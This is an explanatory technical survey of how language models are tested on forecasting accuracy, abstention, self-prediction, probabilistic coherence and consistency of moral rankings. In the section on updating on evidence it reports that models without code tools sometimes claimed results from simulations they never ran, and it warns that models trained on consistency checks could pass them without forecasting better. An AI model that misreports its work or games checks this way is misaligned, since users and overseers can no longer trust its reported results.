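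Live tests avoid the problem by asking only about the future. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced an automatically updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. The questions come from nine sources, which include "dataset" sources, such as series of stock prices and economic statistics, and "market" sources, which are prediction markets and forecasting websites. In the original study, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model on a sample of 200 questions.

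According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.117. A preview of Grok 4.20 improved on that with 0.102 a year later, in October 2025. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still ahead of the best model by 0.017. The institute extrapolated that models would match them in November 2026.

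AI systems probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. These systems can use search, several models and other tools, so their scores don't show what a single model can do unaided. Scott Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialized systems.

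The human forecasts are a weak baseline for this comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute acknowledges that the earliest group of superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common. It adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. Good Judgment, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, objects to comparing forecasters on different questions. The objection is sound, although the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

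Market questions have another weakness, because ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price. *The copier line* (2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, compared each of 527 entries with the score for copying that price. It found that 442 did significantly worse than copying and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the price when tested alone, which is defensible because other people had already singled them out. For most entries, then, a good score on market questions comes from the market price, and testers who supply a price should report what copying it would score.

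Metaculus has a better human comparison because its bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same months. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then compared their pooled forecasts with the professionals' pooled forecasts. Wilson (2026) published the latest results on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

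| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. The 95% interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so it doesn't show which team was better, but it rules out a gap like those of 2025. The best people are still slightly ahead of the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Pooling forecasts helps only if the forecasters are good. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

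Forecasters can also score well on average while all erring in the same direction on one subject. Alexander reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI did solve one, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.90. One such miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses on the same subject are a calibration failure, which testers can find only by scoring each subject separately.

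A model that does well on ordinary forecasts may not do well on the questions a decision-maker asks. Alexander reports that around late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found models significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The institute's experts told him that models are probably still worse at these than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing tests with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they have the decision's measured effect as well as the forecast. A good Brier score also doesn't show that a model's forecasts are logically consistent with one another, because each forecast is scored separately.

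### Declining to answer

Whether a model should guess or decline to answer when it is uncertain depends on the scoring. If only correct answers count, guessing never lowers the score. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining scores 0, then answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% when the penalty is 1 point and 90% when it is 9. A tester should state the penalty in the question, because a model can't work out the right threshold without it.

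OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | 99% |

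By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions a model answers wrongly, which would be 26% and 75% here. But on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions, the testing firm Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the combined number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted, as in the last column of the table.

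Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The lowest rate on the benchmark is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it knows little or makes many false statements. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and is 0 when the two are equally common. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate is high even though its answers are usually correct. A model with 30% accuracy and a hallucination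 rate of 25% would have a lower rate than Fable but would answer more questions wrongly, 17.5% of the total.

Comparisons over time can also mislead. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, against 92% for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the improvement came from declining to guess. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that guessing increased again, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Leaked answers don't seem to be a problem, because across 86 models, scores on the published questions were almost identical to scores on the secret ones.

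### Predicting their own success

An agent that takes on a task it can't do may waste money or break something, so it helps if the agent can judge its chances of success beforehand. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this ability in three experiments with Llama, GPT and Claude models.

The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. A model read each task and stated the probability that it would solve the task in one attempt. It tried the task in a separate conversation. Barkan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the problem in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast.

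Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models generally weren't less overconfident or better at predicting which tasks they would solve, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily and these predictions seemed to improve. Even so, most Claude models predicted which tasks they would solve less accurately than several Llama and GPT models did.

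Another experiment tested ten models on 499 longer software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model could use tools such as a command line up to 70 times per task. It estimated its chance of success again after every use, and a final time after submitting its work.

The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task, but mostly they didn't. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all four from OpenAI, had significantly better discrimination at the end than after the first step. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. Their confidence then slowly rose on the tasks they would fail, which erased the improvement. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the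 others.

In the remaining experiment, each model was offered nine BigCodeBench tasks, one at a time. If it accepted a task, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. If it declined, it neither earned nor lost money. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Two newer models got a slightly adjusted set. Each sequence had nine tasks, and the researchers used all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the offers were worth accepting. A model that accepted every task, or declined every task, would earn nothing on average. One that accepted only the solvable tasks would average 50 cents per offer, and one that accepted 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others would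 average 20 cents.

All the models stayed overconfident, predicting success more than half the time even after repeated failures, but some began accepting fewer offers. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions and earned about nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved most. They had barely become better at telling likely successes from likely failures, so most of their extra profit came from turning down more of the doubtful offers.

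### Did the choices follow the stated confidence?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, and that the poor results came from those probabilities being too high. In the first of two checks, they grouped the offers by how much money the model had at the time. For each group, they looked for a threshold of stated confidence above which the model accepted offers and below which it declined them. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

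Second, they used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. At the threshold t, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w), where u(w) is the value of having w dollars. For every model, the resulting values rose with wealth, as they should for a rational agent.

The second check could hardly have failed, because the equation itself makes the values rise. Rearranged, it sets the value of the next dollar at (1 − t)/t times the value of the last one, which is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1. The evidence for rational choice therefore rests on the first check, which is informative but not conclusive. A model that accepts 95% of offers will fit a very low threshold 95% of the time, whatever its confidence means. Each model also stated its confidence just before its decision in the same short reply, so it could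 have chosen the decision to match the number. Asking for the two in separate conversations would be a stricter test.

The thresholds also suggested that every model was averse to risk. A model that cared only about expected profit would accept a contract at any confidence above 50%. A threshold of 80% implies weighing a loss four times as heavily as an equal gain. But the same threshold would be sensible for a model that had learned from its failures that it succeeds only about half the time when it states 80% confidence. The instructions also encouraged high thresholds, since they told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A tester could separate risk aversion from self-correction by offering the same models bets on events with known probabilities, where they have no overconfidence to correct.

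## Testing whether stated probabilities fit together

A forecast about 2050 can't get a Brier score until 2050, and many consequences that matter to a decision take that long to appear. But a tester can check today whether a model's forecasts contradict one another. If a model gives a city a 30% chance of a major flood by 2040 and a 20% chance of one by 2050, a tester who knows nothing about the city can tell that at least one figure is wrong, because a flood by 2040 is also a flood by 2050.

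A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. No distribution fits both flood forecasts, and an official planning sea defenses might decide differently depending on which one the model gave.

### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting. Suppose a forecaster is willing to buy or sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, at a price in dollars equal to the event's stated probability. A Dutch book is a set of such bets on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. By de Finetti's theorem, the stated probabilities for any finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists.

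*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example with two events, A and B, exactly one of which must happen. The forecaster gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. For each event, a bettor sells the forecaster a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. The forecaster pays $1.10 for the two contracts and gets back exactly $1, losing 10 cents. If the probabilities had added up to less than 1, the bettor would have bought both contracts from the forecaster instead.

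The easy direction of the proof is that no set of bets can guarantee a loss for a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent. Suppose the forecaster gives A probability p and B probability 1 − p. A bettor buys x contracts on A and y on B, where a negative number means selling.

- **If A happens**, the bettor's profit is x(1 − p) − y(1 − p) = (x − y)(1 − p).
- **If B happens**, the profit is −xp + yp = −(x − y)p.

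Neither p nor 1 − p is negative, so the two profits can't both be positive. The same reasoning works for any number of events. If some distribution fits all the stated probabilities, every bet has an expected profit of zero under it. A bet that won in every case would have a positive expected profit, so no such bet can exist.

The harder part of the theorem to prove is that every incoherent set of probabilities allows a Dutch book. This makes the theorem useful for testing because, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, a model that passes the full check can't fail any further test of coherence on the same answers. Andrews also proposes similar checks for preferences. Language models don't usually bet on their forecasts, so the "profit" in these tests only measures how badly the probabilities fit together.

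### Ten checks

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote groups of related questions and asked models each question separately. They applied ten consistency checks to the answers. The last two columns of the table give the correlation, across the forecasting systems they tested, between violations of each check and the Brier score. A positive number means the more consistent systems also tended to be more accurate.

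| Check | Requirement | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
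| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |

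Under the conditional check, a model that gives a bill a 40% chance of passing, and unemployment a 50% chance of rising if it passes, must give a 20% chance to both happening. The expected-evidence check requires the current probability of A to equal the average of what it would become after learning whether B is true, weighted by the chance of each answer. At the clinic, under the doctors' usual habits, 46% of severe patients and 82% of mild ones recover. The two groups are equally large, so a model that outputs these figures must give the next patient a 64% chance of recovery if the patient's severity isn't specified.

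The check is valid only if the questions are related in the way it assumes. For example, "Candidate X wins" and "another candidate wins" can both be false, because the election might not take place. Their probabilities can therefore add up to less than 1, as 0.5 and 0.45 do, but not to more than 1, as 0.5 and 0.7 do.

Paleka and colleagues put violations of different checks in the same unit by imagining a market in which the model's probabilities are the opening prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r gains ln(r/p) if it happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

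In the negation check, a is the stated probability that an event happens and b is the stated probability that it doesn't. The trader moves the first price from a to r and the second from b to 1 − r.

- **If the event happens**, the profit is ln(r/a) + ln(r/(1 − b)).
- **If it doesn't**, the profit is ln((1 − r)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − r)/b).

The guaranteed profit is largest when these are equal, which gives:

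Arbitrage measure = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

When two probabilities should total 1 but are stated as 0.5 and 0.6, the measure is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count any value of 0.01 or more as a failure. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 give only 0.0001. The measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1, so probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.057, even though their total is off by 0.1, the same as for 0.5 and 0.6.

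### Consistency and accuracy in 2024

The models in the study included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, which was then one of the best reasoning models. By the 0.01 standard, o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the market pairs and 52% of the news pairs.

Violations of all ten checks combined correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with it at 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency was a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy. But the researchers tested few forecasting systems, and most of the correlations for single checks differed widely between the two sets of questions.

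The two conditional checks were the most reliable indicators, perhaps because they are harder to pass by accident. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program generated a question related to the original, got the model's forecasts for both, and replaced the original forecast with the one the imaginary trader would have moved it to. This reduced violations of the checks it targeted, most of all for negation, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or performance on the other checks.

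A published set of 3,000 checks, built from 900 questions about events up to 2028, allows longer-range testing. Testers can use the checks now, but they won't know until 2028 whether the more consistent models also answered the questions more accurately.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Answers can pass every check on pairs of events and still be incoherent as a whole. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election and correctly gives any two of them no chance of both winning. Each pair of candidates passes the "and" check, but the three chances add up to 150%.

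Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test all the answers together. They list every outcome that the events can distinguish, then search for the bets whose worst result is best for the bettor:

Guaranteed profit = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The condition limits the total stake to 1. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The answer is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

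The events concerned the next day's return on a stock, divided by the standard deviation of its last 60 daily returns. In one case, the model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model assigned 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The bettor buys a third of a contract on each narrow range and sells a third of a contract on the wide one. The payouts always cancel, so the profit is the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 = 0.01113.

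The profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. At least one of them has to change by that amount to make the whole set coherent, and none has to change by more. In the example, raising both narrow probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes them coherent.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading days from late 2025 and two stocks for each, for a total of 100 stock-days. They gave the models the last 60 returns but not the company's name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which gives 14 possible events, such as "below −1" or "not between 0 and 1". The models gave a probability for each event in a separate session, to four decimal places. The study collected 365,100 answers, including those from the variations described below.

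The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The guaranteed profit from its probabilities averaged 0.0021, far more than rounding could explain, and reached 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.1994, about a hundred times as much. GPT-OSS-120B was also more coherent than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But every model ran with its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each one reasoned.

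Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence varied much more than accuracy, as Andrews and Sarkar emphasize, partly because daily stock returns are mostly unpredictable. If returns followed a bell curve, even a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would score about 0.205 on these 14 events, so skill can affect the score only slightly. The more useful finding is that coherence separated the models more clearly on the same data. Differences between models were statistically clear for 101 of the 105 pairs on guaranteed profit, but for only 32 on Brier score.

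Stated probabilities were less coherent when the questions linked events. When GPT-OSS-120B also had to give probabilities for combinations of two stocks' returns, the average profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. In the linked sets, the probabilities of four combinations had to sum to a single-stock probability. The profit was 0.0010 higher for linked sets than for unlinked ones, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison of two days' returns.

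They also asked about a single day's return 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, nearly four times as high as for the next day. Distance in time may not be the cause of the higher profits, because these questions were also more complicated: the model had to assume the stock would still be trading.

### How the wording and grouping of questions matter

The next table shows how changes to the prompt affected GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence on next-day questions.

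| Change | Incoherence |
|---|---|
| Give the number of past returns in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the past returns itself, then adjust | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
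| Average five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant note | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

A headline may contain real news, so it can reasonably change a forecast, but the new forecasts should still fit together, as should forecasts made after reading the notes. Even the note "I had coffee this morning, by the way" significantly increased incoherence. The increase was largest when the user said they felt optimistic or said they guessed the probability was around 70%. A model that leans toward 70% for every event will contradict itself, because an event and its opposite can't both have a 70% chance.

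Averaging helped little because 95% of the answers were identical on all five runs. The model gave stable answers that contradicted one another, so repeating each question would not have revealed the problem.

Filbry and colleagues found a similar effect when they grouped ForecastBench questions. They tested three models on 30 sets of related events. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and type of error allowed a Dutch book on more than half of the sets. When they asked about all the events in a set in a single conversation, the share of sets that allowed one fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

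Passing in a single conversation is weaker evidence, however. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes that a model shown all the options together can make its probabilities fit by simple arithmetic. If doctors at the clinic will ask about different outcomes on different days, the tester should use separate conversations. A single conversation is more realistic if one agent will keep all its forecasts in view while it plans. Andrews adds that the model should have the same role throughout, since it isn't clear that forecasts given in different roles ought to agree.

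### Updating on new evidence

A model's probabilities before and after it learns something should also fit together. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis were true, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins. Each model received the starting probabilities of eight types of protein and the exact rules by which each type produced measurements. It then chose experiments and updated its probabilities after each result. Without extended reasoning, every model's final probability for the true type was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal calculator that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models' updates were nearly exact, and Gemma-4-31B matched the calculator.

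A harder version required a computer simulation. The models recognized this, but when they had no tool for running code, they sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal calculator once it could run Python. A tester should therefore decide in advance whether the model may use tools, and check that it ran any calculation it reports.

### Coherent but wrong

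A forecaster's probabilities can all fit together and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Coherence also doesn't show that a model understands what an action would cause. Half of the clinic's patients get treatment. Under the doctors' usual habits, 58% of treated patients and 70% of untreated patients recover, which average to the overall rate of 64%. A model that gives 58% and 70% as the results of treating everyone and treating no one passes the expected evidence check, although the correct answers are 70% for treating everyone and 55% for treating no one. The check applies to recovery rates given that we observe whether a patient was treated, not to the rates that would result from imposing a treatment decision. A tester who applies it to the correct answers would wrongly report an error, because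 they average to 62.5%.

A model's stated probabilities can also look coherent because they are extreme. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) used two-step questions. Once a model has the answer to the first step, it should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. A Qwen model's confidence, stated in words, broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%. When the same model rated several rival answers to one question, its confidence in them added up to about 600% on average.

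Measuring confidence by how often 16 answers agreed gave better calibration, but the resulting probabilities broke the rule on 31% of the questions. This doesn't prove the model's beliefs were incoherent because, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between answers may not reflect what the model believes. With only 16 answers, the measured agreement can also be off by more than 10 percentage points by chance.

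### Training for coherence

Training can make forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts that GPT-5.1 made using web search. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote roughly six related questions, and GPT-5.1 forecast those too. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read each group's forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and produced new forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

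The table shows changes from the original forecasts on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. "Sums" covers probabilities that should add up to 1, and "ordering" covers cases where one event implies another. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations, sums | Violations, ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No training for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
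| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten attempts at the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, no trained model | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Training for consistency greatly reduced contradictions but did not improve accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain depended on reading the reasoning behind the forecasts, and ten attempts at the same question were about as useful for improving accuracy as forecasts of related questions. GPT-5.1 removed all the contradictions when told to, but this made the forecasts worse.

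An example from the paper helps explain why coherence alone achieves so little. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this change makes the first forecast wrong but lowers the pair's total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025. Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts never increases this total, but it can worsen the one forecast that somebody needs.

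*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of consistency. When a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times in a row and can see its earlier answers, its probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, since it has learned nothing new. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities did drift this way over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Training models to avoid the drift reduced it substantially without lowering accuracy.

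Training for accuracy can also improve coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news stories, and rewarded it only for accurate and well-calibrated answers. Its forecasts improved, and it did much better on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks for long-term predictions.

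Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained directly on consistency checks could learn to satisfy them without forecasting any better. Good results on those checks would then no longer be a sign of accuracy. A developer who trains on some checks should keep others out of training, and should also score the model on questions whose outcomes are already known.

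## Testing whether value judgements are consistent

At the clinic, a recovery adds 100 points and a treatment subtracts 10, so one recovery offsets ten treatments. Treating 100 patients instead of none produces 15 extra recoveries, which is worthwhile only if each recovery offsets more than about 6.7 treatments. Suppose a tester leaves out the points and asks the model to use its own values. If the model decides that a recovery offsets ten treatments in one conversation and five in another, its advice will change from treating the patients to not treating them, even if it predicts every effect correctly.

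### What consistency requires

- **Transitivity:** whoever ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C.
- **Indifference to order and wording:** the choice stays the same when the tester swaps the options or rephrases the question.
- **Stable trade-offs:** the rate of exchange between two goods is the same however the tester measures it.

Someone with stable trade-offs who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock should be willing to swap the clock for the lamp if the swap costs less than $10. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' estimates of what a person would pay were consistent in this way. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers.

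A consistent ranking can still be a terrible one. For example, a model that ranked saving the cost of one treatment above any number of recoveries would pass all three tests. Consistency also doesn't require the same priorities in every situation. A model can reasonably judge cruelty to be worse than disloyalty when the cruelty is severe, but not when it is trivial. If two options are almost equally good, choosing differently on different runs isn't a meaningful contradiction.

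### The money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that a person with circular preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently owns C. A trader offers B in exchange for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1. If the person would pay more than $1 for each swap, they accept every trade and end up owning C again with $3 less. The trader can repeat this indefinitely, so philosophers call it a money pump.

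The argument assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout and that they don't see what the trader is doing. Language models seldom trade this way, but circular preferences also make a model's recommendations depend entirely on the order in which it compares the options. If it compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, it will recommend C. If it starts with B and C, it will recommend A, and if it starts with A and C, it will recommend B.

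### When choices are probabilities

A model might choose A over B 60% of the time, so a tester has to decide what counts as a ranking. Three standards are common:

- **Single ranking:** some ranking exists such that, in every pair, the model chooses the higher option at least half the time.
- **Decisive single ranking:** the same, but at least 90% of the time.
- **Mixture of rankings:** the model behaves as if it drew a complete ranking at random before each choice and followed it.

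A set of choices can meet the standard for a single ranking and fail the one for a mixture, or the reverse.

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Single ranking? | Mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | No | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | Yes | No |

Suppose the model chooses A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.45. It then usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle, so no single ranking fits. A mixture of rankings does fit, with A-B-C drawn 45% of the time, B-C-A 15%, C-A-B 15% and C-B-A 25%. A is above B in the first and third rankings (0.6 in total), B is above C in the first two (also 0.6), and A is above C only in the first (0.45).

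If a model chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time, the ranking A-B-C fits because all three probabilities are at least one half, but no mixture of rankings fits. A mixture would have to rank A above B in 95% of draws and B above C in 95%, so both would hold in at least 90% of draws. A would then rank above C in at least 90% of draws, but the model chooses A over C only 55% of the time.

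### Seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied these standards to five models. It used seven principles from moral psychology: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each vignette, or short description, showed someone violating one principle. For example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), or an ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

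Seven principles make 21 pairs. For each pair, the model had to choose which of two situations was morally worse, answering only "1" or "2". The researchers took the situations from an earlier collection of vignettes and grouped them by people's severity ratings, which gave six versions of the 21 pairs. They presented each version in two orders, making 12 sets per model and 60 in all. They read the choices from the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the model's first token. They therefore had to switch off extended reasoning and exclude Claude models, for which these probabilities aren't available.

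| Sets that met each standard | Single ranking | Decisive single ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

The 60% is far above chance, since only 5,040 of the about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 yes/no comparisons, or 0.24%, are free of cycles. The 22% for mixtures may understate how orderly the choices were, because the test allows almost no error. If a model chose A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 91% of the time, the set would fail, because a mixture requires A over C at least 98% of the time. Llama 4's one decisive set failed the mixture test.

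Swapping the two situations in each pair should change nothing, but it changed the ranking, or the list of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. The changes ranged from tiny to drastic. In GPT-5.2's most severe set, only authority and sanctity traded places, while in Grok's, liberty went from first place to last and loyalty from last to first.

### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before they look for a ranking. The average can contain a ranking that none of the original sets of answers has, as an invented example shows.

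| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Cycle |
| Another set | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | B, A, C |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 | A, B, C |

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad, as most people in an earlier study had done. But Gemini hadn't fitted a mixture in any of its separate sets, and the averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok didn't match the ranking from any of their separate sets. The researchers write that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking didn't either, but their appendix lists that same ranking for one of the six severity levels, in both orders.

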